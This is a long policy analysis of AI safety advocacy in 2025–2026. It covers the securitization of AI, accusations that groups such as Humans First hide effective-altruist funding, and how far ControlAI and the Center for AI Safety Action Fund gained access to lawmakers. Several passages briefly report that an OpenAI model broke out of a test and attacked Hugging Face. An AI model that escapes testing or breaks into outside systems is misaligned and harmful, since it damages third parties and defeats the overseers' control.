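In March 2025, Leicht answered that none of this was inevitable. The Pentagon's AI contracts, including one with Scale AI, were a tiny part of its budget. When Trump presented Stargate, a $500 billion private plan to build computing power for OpenAI, he spoke almost entirely about its civilian effects, though he could easily have claimed a military triumph. China's government seemed to manage its AI companies more like carmakers than arms manufacturers.

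Washington also had good reasons to hold back. Customers and investors were already paying for progress, and a government takeover might scare them off. Trump's allies in the technology industry wanted less government. Consumer electronics and the internet had both become vital to national power while staying mostly in private hands.

Leicht thought that confident predictions of securitization were helping to bring it about. AI companies could hope that close ties to the government would keep out new competitors. Defense contractors could expect more work, and Alexandr Wang, a co-author of *Superintelligence Strategy*, ran one. Safety advocates could hope that Republicans who would never regulate a commercial product might agree to control a strategic weapon. Other groups then heard that securitization was coming and adjusted their proposals, which made it look even more certain.

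He allowed that an outside shock could overcome all these obstacles, and within 18 months he had changed his mind about the outcome. In 2026 the White House issued an executive order giving the government an early look at powerful new models. The arrangement was officially voluntary, and the threshold for including a model was classified. Ten days later, the administration imposed export controls on Fable 5, a model Anthropic had released three days earlier. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, a commentary from the British defense think tank RUSI, described the two measures as the clearest signs yet that governments were securitizing the most advanced AI. Then an OpenAI model broke out of a test and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

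That summer, in *Locked Down*, Leicht wrote that securitization "will happen", and called his new attitude "optimistic fatalism". He said the export controls had taken Fable 5 off the market altogether, and that no sensible company would now release such a model without asking first. He attributed the change mainly to alarming events and frightened officials. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, for example, got involved because small banks were worried about cyberattacks.

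His account supports the reply that governments have reasons of their own, but it doesn't settle whether advocates sped things up by making security the natural way to talk about AI. The results so far match the critics' predictions only partly. They were right about secrecy, since the White House declined to publish its framework for access to advanced models. Their prediction that security fears would lead to deregulation fits less well, because the government kept an American company from selling its best product, a much stronger step than the reporting rules in Biden's order.

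Even so, the measures that Leicht and RUSI describe mainly control who can use a finished model. OpenAI's model attacked Hugging Face during a test, before any customer had access to it. In the Center for AI Policy's analogy, users are the pilots and the model is the aircraft, and the government was checking pilots more strictly just as an aircraft failed on its own.

### The dilemma for a group choosing its words

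A group that adopts security language but keeps its old requests may seem to be only pretending to have changed its views. If it changes its requests to be more convincing, the easiest ones to give up are those the administration dislikes most, such as limits on American companies and agreements with China. Those requests would also do the most to slow an arms race. By Leicht's reasoning, the group has to give up something it values before officials will believe it, and that may be its opposition to the arms race.

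Avoiding security language has also become harder because security agencies are now involved, whether advocates like it or not. In 2026, Leicht advised working with the trend while trying to distribute power more widely. He wanted civilian agencies to keep a role, Congress to pass a law soon, and independent evaluators to become so good at testing AI that intelligence agencies couldn't claim to be the only experts. A group could use security language to support all of these goals without promising to beat a rival.

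He had earlier proposed a different solution in *Unbundling the AI Safety Pitch*, the sequel to his February 2025 essay. The movement would divide into more varied organizations with different policies, so that it could take more risks and one group's failure would do less harm to the others. One group could then work sincerely on national security while another campaigned against the race. But officials would have to believe that the groups were really separate, which would be difficult while so many relied on money from Coefficient Giving.

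## The charge of concealment and the replies

Since 2024, critics on the right have argued that the movement's many organizations are really one, with the same donors paying the same people to make the same demands under names and in words that conservatives won't recognize. This is a charge of concealment, which means hiding a belief, aim, funder or origin that the audience would consider relevant. Concealment is different from choosing which true reason to stress, which nearly every campaign does.

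When a group gives a new, security-based reason for an old request, its defenders and critics agree that the request hasn't changed. Defenders call the new reason an honest translation, while critics say only the packaging has changed. Comparing requests therefore can't settle the argument, which depends on who set up the group, what those people believe, and what they say when asked.

### From SB 1047 to the "Doomer Industrial Complex"

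From the New World, a newsletter that opposed SB 1047, published an early version of the charge in 2024. It said that effective altruists in Washington had begun using the language of counterterrorism and national security to argue for laws to slow or stop AI, and that in California they were recasting SB 1047 as a bill about bioterrorism. It cited MIRI's remark about watered-down messages as evidence. But the same article compared the change to that of a politician who wins a primary and then has to speak to everyone, which is normal in politics.

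A year later, the Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence* made a similar argument about China. It described the movement's support for chip export controls as growing out of its fear that AI could be apocalyptic. An official who reads a proposal for those controls might never learn of that fear. But the article also mentioned China's military uses of AI as a reason for the controls, and a person can sincerely support them for both reasons.

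In November 2025, David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, gave the charge its best-known name, the "Doomer Industrial Complex". *You don't hate AI because of genuine dislike* (Roytburg, 2025) reports that he blamed Americans' distrust of AI on this complex, which he described as a $1 billion campaign by donors linked to effective altruism. He relied on the researcher Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who had mapped hundreds of groups that favor strict AI rules and traced much of their money to Dustin Moskovitz, Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, Ethereum creator Vitalik Buterin and Sam Bankman-Fried. Sacks also said that 83% of people polled in China thought AI's benefits outweighed its harms, compared with 39% in the United States, and took the gap as a sign that "propaganda money" had changed the American debate.

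The donations are real, but Sacks inferred their effect on public opinion. China and the United States differ in many ways besides their charities. Matthew Adelstein, a student who writes about effective altruism, told Roytburg that people mostly worry about cheating, bias and lost jobs, while the donors worry about catastrophe. Open Philanthropy replied that it supported "thoughtful nonpartisan work" on risks that leaders of both parties recognized. Eight days after the article appeared, Open Philanthropy changed its name to Coefficient Giving. Sacks's followers may have seen the timing as confirmation, but the organization's leaders had been debating a new name since February.

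Sacks came to the White House from the venture capital firm Craft Ventures. The Revolving Door Project, a watchdog that follows federal appointees, concluded from his financial disclosure that he stood to gain tremendously from deregulation. That is a good reason to check his claims, but it doesn't make them false.

The largest figures came from the Bull Moose Project, an advocacy group that supports Trump's "America First" agenda. In late April 2026 it published a report on effective altruist donors and the people behind Anthropic. The group's summary, *The $43 Billion Machine*, says this network had already spent $5.9 billion and promised another $37.8 billion. The group accused the donors of using front groups to "launder donor intent through the language of 'safety' and 'governance.'" Its report also said the network had hired Republican lobbyists "to provide them cover", as quoted in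 the Washington Examiner's *From effective altruists to MAGA* (2026).

The $5.9 billion is a poor measure of spending on AI. It includes $3.9 billion in grants from Coefficient Giving, which has spent heavily on global health and other causes unrelated to AI. The group also counts Reid Hoffman, a technology investor who is publicly enthusiastic about AI, among the funders.

Its figures on party politics are more relevant, because a Republican who hears that a group is nonpartisan might reasonably want to know them. By its count, 99.8% of the network's $611 million in political donations went to Democrats. In a 2024 survey that Forlini cites, 70% of effective altruists leaned left.

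The Bull Moose Project, a 501(c)(4) like several of the groups it criticizes, agrees with the industry that federal law should override state AI laws. But in 2023 and 2024, according to Wikipedia's *Bull Moose Project*, it asked candidates to refuse donations from Big Tech. In 2026 a new group, Humans First, was asking candidates to refuse donations from large AI companies, and it became the critics' main example of deception.

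### Humans First

Transformer's August 2026 article *The Jan 6 organizer getting conservatives riled up about AI* is the fullest account of the group. Transformer receives funding from Coefficient Giving, so its reporters had no obvious reason to exaggerate the group's links to effective altruism.

The idea came partly from Joe Allen, who covered technology for *War Room*, the podcast of former Trump strategist Steve Bannon. Allen objects to the hope that technology can take people beyond human limits, and he thinks this hope should especially trouble Christians. He never believed that AI would ruin everyone, but he thought the warnings were compelling enough to start a social movement. In May 2025 he summed up his view as "Humans First". That year he met Oliver Zhang and Dan Hendrycks, who run the Center for AI Safety, and he says the three began discussing a new organization in the summer.

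In January 2026 Zhang and Arunim Agarwal, a colleague at the center, incorporated the group that became Humans First. It was incorporated in California, and the center gave it a loan. The group called itself nonpartisan and had a left wing and a right wing. Alexander McCoy, who had helped organize events for Kamala Harris's presidential campaign, led the left wing. Staff at the center asked several people in AI safety who could lead the right wing. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, a former Tea Party organizer, suggested Amy Kremer.

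Kremer was a founder of the Tea Party movement and of Women for Trump. She also helped organize the January 6, 2021, rally in Washington that preceded the attack on the Capitol, although she did not take part in the attack. It would be hard to call her a progressive. Steinhauser said he valued her ability to inspire others to act.

The group held nine town halls in the first weeks of March, beginning in Florida. A reporter for Spitfire News, an independent news site, attended one in a Manhattan church. More than fifty people came, and most seemed liberal. The three speakers had all worked on left-wing campaigns, while Allen sat at the back. The speakers asked politicians to refuse money from 11 companies and their large investors. Anthropic was on the list, which counts against the view that the group was a front for Anthropic's allies.

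Half an hour into the meeting, Sacks shared an essay on X about the group and called it "a censorship power play". NBC News' *MAGA and progressives unite to push back on big AI* reported that his post drew more than 21 million views. Elon Musk, whose company xAI builds advanced AI, also shared the essay and called it "troubling".

The essay was The Dossier's *Astroturf and EA Dollars*, by the conservative writer Jordan Schachtel. He wrote that Zhang and Agarwal "did not advertise their day jobs" at the Center for AI Safety, which had received more than $12 million from Coefficient Giving. He said they had also kept themselves out of view, since the group's website did not name them. Schachtel argued that conservatives distrusted effective altruists' donors and institutions, so effective altruists needed a group that seemed unconnected to them. He thought they had recruited Allen to hide the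 connection. By August, Schachtel was a policy adviser to Innovation Council Action, a group that promotes Trump's AI agenda and that Sacks had endorsed.

Allen told NBC News that nobody had "head-hunted and stooged" him and that he had held his views for years. The Center for AI Safety wrote on X that "the less influence [effective altruism] has on AI safety, the better". Hendrycks repeated that opinion at length in September, so it was probably sincere. But the post didn't address Schachtel's point about where the center's money had come from.

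A month after the New York meeting, Humans First relaunched as an organization of "grassroots conservatives" fighting for an "America First AI policy", with Kremer as its chair. She told the Washington Examiner that the cross-party plan had been a great idea in theory, but left and right use different words and work in different ways. The group's left wing began forming its own organization, and McCoy later departed. Allen left because he wanted a movement outside the parties. In Transformer's view, the attacks on the group played a significant role in the relaunch, since critics such as Sacks and the investor Marc Andreessen had influence with Trump.

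Kremer's language suited her new audience. In an April newspaper column, Kremer (2026) warned of "globalist money" in Washington and told "Big AI billionaires" that the Trump movement was not for sale.

On May 18 the group released a letter to Trump from more than 60 of his supporters, including Bannon, Kremer and Steinhauser. According to Axios' *60+ MAGA allies tell Trump to vet AI before release*, they asked for mandatory testing and government approval of dangerous AI systems before release. They cited the risks of bioweapons, attacks on infrastructure and manipulation of financial markets. The passages Axios published do not mention extinction. The request resembles the licensing that Senator Blumenthal proposed in 2023. This is good evidence for the critics' claim that old demands come back with new reasons.

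The letter revived the accusation that Humans First was astroturf, a campaign that poses as a grassroots movement while hiding its organizers or funders. Kremer told the Washington Examiner that she did not know Moskovitz and that the group had taken no money from him. She added that he had not given to the Center for AI Safety for several years, and that Humans First had separated from the center before she joined.

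The criticism continued after the relaunch. In June, Berrien wrote in *Fake MAGA?*, an article for the conservative Daily Wire, that Humans First organized its protests through Action Network, a platform for progressive groups. A researcher at the conservative Capital Research Center had noticed this in the group's privacy policy. Berrien also called the group's nonpartisan description a retreat from "America First", but the nonpartisan description came first. He was relying on NBC's report from March, before the relaunch. In July, Curtis (2026) made a similar charge in *There's a Hidden Left-Wing Network Powering the 'Conservative' Rebellion Against Data Centers*, published in Townhall, another conservative outlet.

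An executive at the Republican consultancy Targeted Victory claimed that photographs of the protesters were AI-generated, but Transformer found that this was apparently wrong. Transformer's *The GOP consultancy at the heart of the industry's AI fight* notes that a co-founder of Targeted Victory helps run Leading the Future, the AI industry's main super PAC. At a July protest in New Jersey, Transformer's reporter met more than 30 people of different politics who were trying to stop a local data center. Most knew little about Humans First beyond its name. Real protesters don't disprove the charge of astroturfing, because people can join a protest in good faith without knowing who organized it.

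The table separates what reporters have established about the group from what its critics infer.

| Claim | Status | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Center for AI Safety staff incorporated Humans First | Documented | Transformer and The Dossier agree |
| The center incubated it and lent it money | Documented | An organizer told NBC News; Kremer later said the group had not repaid the loan |
| Moskovitz's foundation gave the center more than $10 million | Documented | Transformer, for late 2022 to early 2024 |
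| Some of that money reached Humans First | Inferred | The center made the loan, but nobody has shown which donor's money it used |
| The founders recruited conservatives as a disguise | Inferred | They did look for a conservative leader, but openly set up a left wing too |
| Criticism caused the April relaunch | Inferred | Transformer thinks it contributed; Kremer gives practical reasons |
| The group's real aim is censorship | Inferred, on weak evidence | Schachtel cites no Humans First proposal to restrict political speech |

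Kremer's denial is partly a matter of definition. Humans First has been a separate company since January, so it may well have formally left the center before she arrived. But the center's staff helped find her, and Humans First still owed the center money in August.

### The investigations of autumn 2026

The charge spread on September 8, when Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned and warned publicly about the dangers of AI in a post that drew more than 170 million views. A Pentagon account soon posted the slogan "Americanism, not effective altruism", and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth accused the movement of "sanctimonious rhetoric", according to Forlini. She reported that Trump and other opponents of regulation were using attacks on effective altruism to discredit a much broader public anxiety about AI.

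Ben Goertzel, a researcher who has spent decades trying to build human-level AI, made a more specific accusation. In *Jacob Coxon and the Effective-Altruism Media-Hacking Playbook*, Goertzel (2026) argued that Coxon had belonged to the movement before he joined OpenAI or Anthropic and had timed his exit with its help, and so was not an ordinary programmer who had suddenly become alarmed. Yet Goertzel also thought that Coxon's fear "seems heartfelt". If so, Coxon gave his real reason for resigning, though he may have left out part of his history.

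In *The Emerging AI Safety Blob* (September 21, 2026), the Foundation for Freedom Online, which campaigns against what it calls the "censorship industry", pointed out that some AI safety experts had previously worked on disinformation. It also criticized METR, an independent evaluator of AI systems, because METR's chief executive had supported open borders. The foundation inferred from these backgrounds that AI safety was developing the way social media censorship had. Evaluators' previous jobs may justify questions about their work, but they don't show what the safety tests measure.

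The most detailed investigation, *How Effective Altruists Coordinated the AI Slowdown Narrative* (Wang, 2026), appeared on October 29 in *The Stanford Review*, a conservative student newspaper that the investor Peter Thiel co-founded and Sacks once edited. It examined *Pacing the Frontier*, a July open letter in which 1,300 employees of AI companies asked the government to slow the automation of AI research. The letter was supported by two nonprofits, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode, and appeared a week after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face. Wang showed that Page Hedley, one of Guidelight's leaders, had used the Effective Altruism Forum since 2015, spoken at an effective altruism conference and worked for Longview Philanthropy.

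These connections are real and easy to check, but Wang used them to support a much larger claim, that effective altruists had carried out a "premeditated effort" to exploit the incident. The organizers had openly credited both nonprofits, and any competent campaign would produce a letter a week after a widely reported break-in. Wang treats a bill by Congressman Ted Lieu as part of the same sequence, but Lieu had already shown his interest by signing the extinction statement in 2023. Some of the links are also weak. Wang counts a job at the Roots of Progress Institute as a tie to effective altruism, although that institute exists to promote technological progress.

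*Who is behind the AI safety backlash?* (Johnston, 2026) investigates the accusers instead. Tyler Johnston, who is sympathetic to the safety groups, used AI tools to collect more than 10,000 posts from X and sorted them into nine lines of attack, such as calling effective altruism a "doomer cult". Each attack became more common immediately after Coxon resigned. Many of the most active accounts belonged to the White House, the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, or political groups that the industry funds. Johnston concluded that the accusation fits the accusers as much as it fits their targets.

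Johnston's method has the same weakness as Wang's. People with similar views often react to the same news at the same time without anyone coordinating them. He found that some prominent accounts had no known ties to the industry, and he accepted that safety groups are well funded and deserve skepticism. He did document that many of the people demanding to know who funds AI safety have a financial or political stake in the answer.

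### Complaints from inside effective altruism

Effective altruists have made the same complaint about Anthropic. In early 2025 WIRED asked the company's president, Daniela Amodei, about the movement. She said that she was "not the expert on effective altruism", did not identify with the term, and thought it "a bit of an outdated term". Amanda Askell, an early employee, said she had met effective altruists at the company but that it was "not a theme of the organization".

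Members of the effective altruism movement were astonished. Amodei's husband, Holden Karnofsky, co-founded Open Philanthropy and had joined Anthropic that January. The couple's 2017 wedding page said they were both "excited about effective altruism". Her brother Dario, the chief executive, was the 43rd person to sign a pledge, organized by the movement's founders, to give away at least 10% of his income. The head of the Centre for Effective Altruism sat on the trust that can exercise significant control over the company, and Moskovitz, Tallinn and Bankman-Fried had all been early investors.

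The member who compiled most of these links didn't mind if the Amodeis rejected the label, but complained that they had played down ties anyone could verify, which made it harder to trust the company when more was at stake. An Anthropic employee replied that the quotations were misleading on their own, but that journalists often search for the most damaging thing a person has said. The employee also thought the company should be less evasive about the connection. Others in the discussion found it unfair to use a wedding page against anyone.

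The philosopher Émile Torres, who considers effective altruism a dangerous cult, later went further and called Anthropic "basically an EA organization" in *Anthropic’s IPO and Why You Don't Hate Effective Altruism Enough* (2026). The employee more carefully described Anthropic as much closer to effective altruism than almost any other large company, but well short of being part of the movement.

Effective altruists joked about the episode on April 1, 2025. In a spoof press release, the Centre for Effective Altruism announced that it would stop identifying with effective altruism, because the best way to do good was "to deny any association" with it. It would keep its staff, methods and goals, "just with better PR". One reader thought it was too accurate for an April Fools' joke. Schachtel and the Bull Moose Project later accused the movement of doing almost exactly what the spoof described.

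The members had a practical reason to be annoyed. When successful people stop using a label, those who still use it look more marginal, and critics can present each departure as evidence of something to hide.

### Who names their donors

In the spring of 2026 Transformer called on AI safety super PACs to reveal who was funding them. Super PACs must disclose their donors, but a 501(c)(4) doesn't have to. Public First Action, a 501(c)(4), had passed at least $5.5 million to its super PACs. Its only publicly known donor was Anthropic, which had given $20 million on the condition that none of it would influence federal elections, so the $5.5 million must have come from other donors, whom voters could not identify.

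Public First Action declined to discuss its donors, though its website listed "Accountability and Transparency" as its top issue for AI companies. Michael Cohen, an AI researcher who had openly given $500,000 to one of the super PACs, told Transformer that the arrangement "seems pretty standard". It is common in Washington, but it is a strange choice for a movement whose opponents mainly accuse it of hiding where its money comes from.

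The industry's record on disclosing donors is mixed. Leading the Future named all the donors to its super PAC, including Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI president Greg Brockman, but its nonprofit arm, Build American AI, does not disclose its donors. When a reporter asked the nonprofit's head, Nathan Leamer, for a list, he criticized the reporter's funders and provided no names, according to Transformer's *The tech non-profit sending most of its money to the consultancy*. Transformer's *What’s happened to MAGA’s $100m AI push?* explains that Innovation Council Action, which Schachtel advises, claimed to have $100 million to spend but does not have to say who gave it.

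Build American AI, a nonprofit, has also done something very close to what critics allege about Humans First. The Tech Oversight Project (2026), a group that campaigns against large technology companies, drew attention to a WIRED investigation into Build American AI's social media advertising. The nonprofit had used outside vendors to seek "left-of-center" influencers whose followers were mostly left-leaning women interested in family and lifestyle, and viewers weren't told who was paying.

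Disclosure by safety groups mattered more as they grew richer. By mid-October, *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026) described safety PACs as "a major funding force" in the midterm elections, while Leading the Future had reported no new donations for the quarter.

### A test for concealment

Critics often treat any link to effective altruism as proof of deception, and advocates often treat any true statement as proof of honesty. Four questions give a fairer result:

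1. Do the speakers believe the reason they give?
2. Do they deny their main reason when someone asks about it?
3. Do they disclose who founded and funds the group?
4. Would the audience decide differently if it knew?

A group that gives a reason it doesn't believe is being deceptive, regardless of who funds it. A group that gives a sincere reason can still conceal something if it lies when asked or hides its backers. Asking whether the audience would care about an undisclosed fact rules out trivial ones. Few readers of an open letter would care that an organizer once had a forum account, but many would care if a rival company had paid for the letter.

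The people who speak for Humans First seem to believe what they say. Kremer told the Washington Examiner that stories about chatbots manipulating children had brought her to the issue, and she told Transformer that she hadn't heard of effective altruism until a few months earlier. Allen's views are older than the organization. The founders' motives are less clear, though a founder could sincerely care about both everyday harms and existential risk. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* suggests that everyday worries could be a "gateway" to concern about existential risk. McCoy told its reporter that people were feeling the everyday problems now, but that this "doesn't mean that they don't believe in Skynet", the murderous AI in the *Terminator* films.

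According to Spitfire News, the organizers told the audience at the New York meeting that AI might surpass human intelligence and kill everyone. They would be unlikely to say this in public if the group's purpose was to hide that larger fear.

Their record on disclosure is weaker. When reporters from NBC and Spitfire News asked about funding in March, organizers told them about the Center for AI Safety. But the website did not name the founders, if Schachtel described it correctly. The group became less open after the relaunch. Kremer would not tell Transformer how large the loan was, and the group did not answer a question about other funders.

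Whether this matters depends on the audience. Renee Spaziani, who helped organize the New Jersey protest, learned on the day of the protest about Kremer's role on January 6 and stayed focused on the data center. Some progressives who had considered joining her were more troubled by the group's conservative ties than by its links to effective altruism. More than 60 Trump supporters, who might be expected to object most, signed the letter after Schachtel's essay had been circulating for two months, so Bannon and the others had every chance to learn about the group's origin. Conservative readers who first encountered Humans First through its "grassroots" description had less chance. Axios' *AI scrambles the political map* reported in August that conservative outlets were disavowing the group.

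Humans First therefore concealed some of its origin from casual readers, though not from anyone who asked in March. It could fix most of the problem by listing its founders, the size of the loan and its other large donors on its website.

The Center for AI Safety Action Fund's origin is easier to trace than its funding. The fund carries its parent's name, and the Center for AI Safety still lists the extinction statement's signatories on its website, where a congressional aide could quickly find them. As a 501(c)(4), the fund doesn't have to name its donors, so an aide would have more trouble learning who pays for its lobbying.

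There is also no public record of the fund's staff denying that they worry about extinction or loss of control. They leave these risks out of short documents for officials, while Hendrycks discusses them freely elsewhere. That is selective, but it isn't concealment in the way a false answer would be.

The doubt is whether the fund believes everything it says about competition. An official who knew how dangerous Hendrycks considers an AI arms race might read the fund's advice to stay ahead very differently. A member of Congress could find out whether that advice is consistent with his view by asking the fund at a public hearing whether it wants the United States to build superintelligence first.

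## Whether the new language won access

Supporters of security language expected it to win access in Washington that talk of extinction might prevent. Access can mean a meeting, an invitation to testify, influence on an official text, or protection from attack by people in power. The evidence for each needs separate treatment, because a group can have hundreds of meetings and no influence, and a text it does influence may never become law.

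### Meetings and invitations to testify

Advocates could get meetings with Congress before they adopted national security language. In May and June 2023, around the time of the extinction statement, one advocate had 50 to 70 meetings with congressional staffers, according to Orpheus and hath's *Speaking to Congressional staffers about AI risk*. The Center for AI Policy, which spoke openly of extinction, later reported 406 meetings with congressional offices. Legis1, a site that follows Congress, reports $531,720 in lobbying by the center's team of three, across eight filings since 2024. One of the three had more than 16 years of experience in the House, and another had advised a congresswoman on technology. That experience probably helped them as much as any choice of words.

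Congress has also heard testimony in both vocabularies. In June 2025, the same committee hearing included Mark Beall and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic. In *Congress Asks Better Questions*, thezvi praised much of Clark's testimony but complained that he "emphasized lesser concerns" and kept pulling back from the most alarming ones. Beall was blunter, describing a race of "humanity against time".

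On September 30, 2026, Daniel Kokotajlo testified to a Senate subcommittee led by Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican. Kokotajlo had resigned from OpenAI partly to speak more freely, and he now runs the AI Futures Project, a small research nonprofit. He told the senators that Anthropic and OpenAI were racing towards superintelligence by automating their own research (Kokotajlo 2026, *Senate Testimony Sept 2026*). He gave about even odds that they would automate it by the end of 2028, and said that humans would then be like the board of directors of a company made up entirely of AIs.

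Lawmakers sometimes raise such fears themselves. At a House roundtable in April 2026, members worried about federal workers giving sensitive data to chatbots and about AI systems that might refuse military orders on moral grounds. The discussion "took a turn toward the existential", according to *Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI* (2026), from Rep. Min's office.

Witnesses can evidently talk about superintelligence and still be invited to testify. But committee chairs choose witnesses for many reasons, including fame and current news, and nobody publishes a list of the people the chairs decided not to invite.

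### How ControlAI briefs lawmakers

ControlAI is the most useful comparison because it uses both vocabularies with the same audience. It tells lawmakers that superintelligence could cause human extinction and is a threat to national security.

Leticia García Martínez, a policy adviser at the group, briefed more than 70 British parliamentarians between late 2024 and mid-May 2025. In *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*, she describes emailing parliamentarians she had never met, following up persistently, and offering each of them 45 minutes. She estimates that 80 to 85% were only somewhat familiar with AI. One staffer told her that ChatGPT was good only for chicken recipes. Many parliamentarians were glad of a chance to ask basic questions.

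She opens by showing lawmakers the 2023 extinction statement and letting them read the names. Some remark that even Bill Gates signed it. She advises against opening with the bare claim that AI poses an extinction risk, because the listener will ask how, and an unknown advocate has little authority to answer. She then explains how developers train AI systems they don't fully understand and why the people building them are worried, and asks for public support. One in three of the lawmakers ControlAI met backed this strong wording, though people had told the organization that none would.

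The text they signed is milder than ControlAI's own position. It has three parts:

- Nobel laureates, AI scientists and company chiefs have said that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority.
- Specialized AI brings benefits, but superintelligent systems "would compromise national and global security".
- Britain should keep its promise to regulate the most powerful AI systems.

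Signatories agree that eminent people have warned that AI might kill everyone, but they don't have to predict this themselves. They directly assert only a danger to security. They also ask for regulation, whereas ControlAI calls for a worldwide ban on superintelligence on the page about its American work. The campaign's success in Britain is therefore evidence for combining warnings about extinction and security with a moderate request.

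### ControlAI's figures

ControlAI's founder, Andrea Miotti (2026), has published running totals. California Insider's *More than 100 UK lawmakers back call for regulations on advanced AI* reports that the campaign gained its hundredth British supporter in the week of December 11, 2025. The fullest account is *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach*, which lgonza wrote with a co-author from Torchbearer Community, a group that some ControlAI staff founded. Both writers disclose the conflict of interest and say that ControlAI had a chance to comment on their draft. ControlAI's undated home page, *Superintelligent AI*, gives the highest total for briefings.

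| Date | Lawmakers briefed | British supporters | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-May 2025 | More than 70, all British | About 1 in 3 of those met | García Martínez |
| December 11, 2025 | Not given | More than 100 | California Insider |
| January 2026 | More than 200 | More than 110 | Miotti |
| March 2026 | 279, and more than 90 US congressional offices | More than 110 | Miotti |
| May 5, 2026 | More than 160 meetings in Britain | 125 | lgonza |
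| Undated | More than 400 in four countries | More than 125 | ControlAI |

This is fast for a team of about three people in Britain who started with no contacts in Parliament. Zero Hour, a climate campaign that also asks parliamentarians to back a specific position, took about five and a half years to win the support of 246.

These counts come from ControlAI or its allies, and they don't show how much the briefings, or the language used in them, persuaded parliamentarians. By May 2026, about 48.5% of the parliamentarians who met ControlAI and had not already supported the campaign signed up afterward. Even if that rate applied to all 160 or so meetings, it would explain only about 80 of the 125 signatures. The others must have signed by email or before a meeting began, so a briefing can't have persuaded them. People who accept a briefing from a stranger are also likely to be more curious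 about AI than their colleagues. And ControlAI has no figures for how many would have signed if its staff had talked only about security, or only about extinction.

A signature is also weak evidence of access to the people who run AI policy. lgonza and the co-author searched British government disclosures from the last quarter of 2024 to the last quarter of 2025. They found at least 530 meetings about AI between ministers and the industry or its supporters, and about one with ControlAI. At the technology department, which leads on AI, they counted 314 meetings with the industry or its supporters and none with ControlAI. ControlAI does say it has briefed the Prime Minister's office, but nearly all its documented access is to ordinary members of Parliament, the House of Lords and the devolved legislatures, who can hold debates and propose amendments but cannot set government policy.

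Two debates in the House of Lords followed ControlAI's campaign, and on March 18, 2026, a cross-party group of MPs proposed an amendment to a government cybersecurity bill. Alex Sobel, a Labour MP who supports ControlAI, drafted it with the organization's help. It would let a minister order the shutdown of data centers or AI systems in an emergency that threatened critical infrastructure, national security or human life on a large scale. Its definition of an emergency uses security language and does not mention "extinction", although a ministerial report on possible causes would have to cover superintelligence. The Commons had not considered the amendment as of May.

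The group's American work is newer and smaller. In about nine months, the equivalent of 1.2 full-time employees met 18 members of Congress and staff from more than 90 offices. Most of those conversations were therefore with aides, and combining them with briefings of elected members in one total overstates the group's access.

### The Action Fund beside ControlAI

The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, by contrast, emphasizes American leadership and leaves extinction out of its short documents for officials.

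| | Center for AI Safety Action Fund | ControlAI |
|---|---|---|
| Wording for officials | US leadership in AI; threats from adversaries | Extinction; threats to national and global security |
| Lobbying spend | About $420,000 in 2025, unconfirmed | Zero declared in Germany for February to December 2025; no known figure for the US or Britain |
| Main requests | Location checks on chips, export controls, more chip factories | Binding regulation in Britain; a global ban on superintelligence in the US |
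| Known results | Some of its requests resemble parts of the AI Action Plan; no known count of meetings | 125 British supporters, two Lords debates, one proposed amendment, hearings in Canada |

The fund's lobbying figure comes from Longterm Wiki's *Center for AI Safety Action Fund*, whose own automated check could not confirm it. ControlAI's German figure, from the Bundestag lobby register (2026), covers a period before the group registered there in January 2026, so it is weak evidence of what the group spends elsewhere.

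The table is not fair evidence that ControlAI has done better. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund may have had many meetings that it never counted publicly, while ControlAI counts its meetings because the totals help it recruit lawmakers and donors. The two groups also ask for different things. A British backbencher can easily sign a statement, but a bill on chip tracking has to get past committees, chipmakers and the White House. The fund publicly thanked the Republican subcommittee chairman Bill Huizenga when it endorsed the Chip Security Act, which suggests that it wanted good relations with the people who decide which bills advance. ControlAI has few such relationships with the British government, according to its allies.

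### The AI Action Plan

The White House published its AI Action Plan in July 2025, four months after the Action Fund and thousands of others sent in advice. The plan includes measures similar to several of the fund's requests. The fund had wanted more intelligence on foreign AI projects, and the White House told agencies to collect and share it. The plan also includes a weaker version of the location checks on chips that the fund wanted. Under the plan, CAISI will test advanced models for national security risks.

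It even includes research on understanding and controlling AI systems, which people who fear extinction have wanted for years. The stated reason is that developers often can't explain why a model does what it does, which makes it hard for the military to rely on.

The plan left out other requests. It adds no requirement for American developers to report on their most advanced models, and it does not make immigration easier for AI scientists.

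The overlap doesn't show that the fund's wording worked, because groups with quite different vocabularies asked for the same things. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank that wants faster innovation, proposed stronger export controls, federal tests of American and foreign models, and ambitious research on AI reliability and security. It also asked for faster construction of data centers and support for open-source AI, both of which are in the plan. ControlAI and the Future of Life Institute had also wanted ways to track or disable chips, and any of these groups could claim credit for the plan's line about chip location.

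Officials had also been using this language for some time. Roll Call's *Winning the AI arms race holds appeal for both parties* (2026) reports that Senator Ted Cruz was describing AI as a contest with China in 2016. R Street's *AI Policy in Congress Mid-2025* (2025) notes that Trump made "America's global AI dominance" the aim of federal policy early in 2025. Industry lobbyists had used the same argument against AI safety groups. A 2024 news report, *In DC, a new wave of AI lobbyists gains the upper hand*, described a campaign led by IBM and Meta that argued strict rules would give China the advantage and had already persuaded key lawmakers to soften some of their more worried rhetoric. When the fund began to speak of American leadership, it was borrowing language from officials and from its opponents, so officials' later use of that language is not evidence of the fund's influence.

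### What officials have said about wording

Officials rarely explain why they agreed to a meeting, and the clearest comment on wording is a complaint about extreme warnings. In *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings* (Solender, 2026), the senior Democrat on a congressional committee, speaking anonymously in September 2026, said that people who make such extreme predictions usually undermine their own credibility. The lawmaker still thought Congress needed to understand AI better and supported a special committee on it, so the warnings had not ended the lawmaker's interest in the subject.

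No official has said as directly that security language gained a group access, though Hawley comes closest. In Raw Story's *Clueless Capitol Hill jolted as latest tech development deemed too dangerous* (2026), he defended his bipartisan bill for federal evaluation of advanced AI as "pretty modest" and said the government had to track national security risks, "because that's a big one". Security arguments clearly appeal to him. But his subcommittee also heard Kokotajlo describe a race to superintelligence, so a group would not necessarily need a security argument to reach him.

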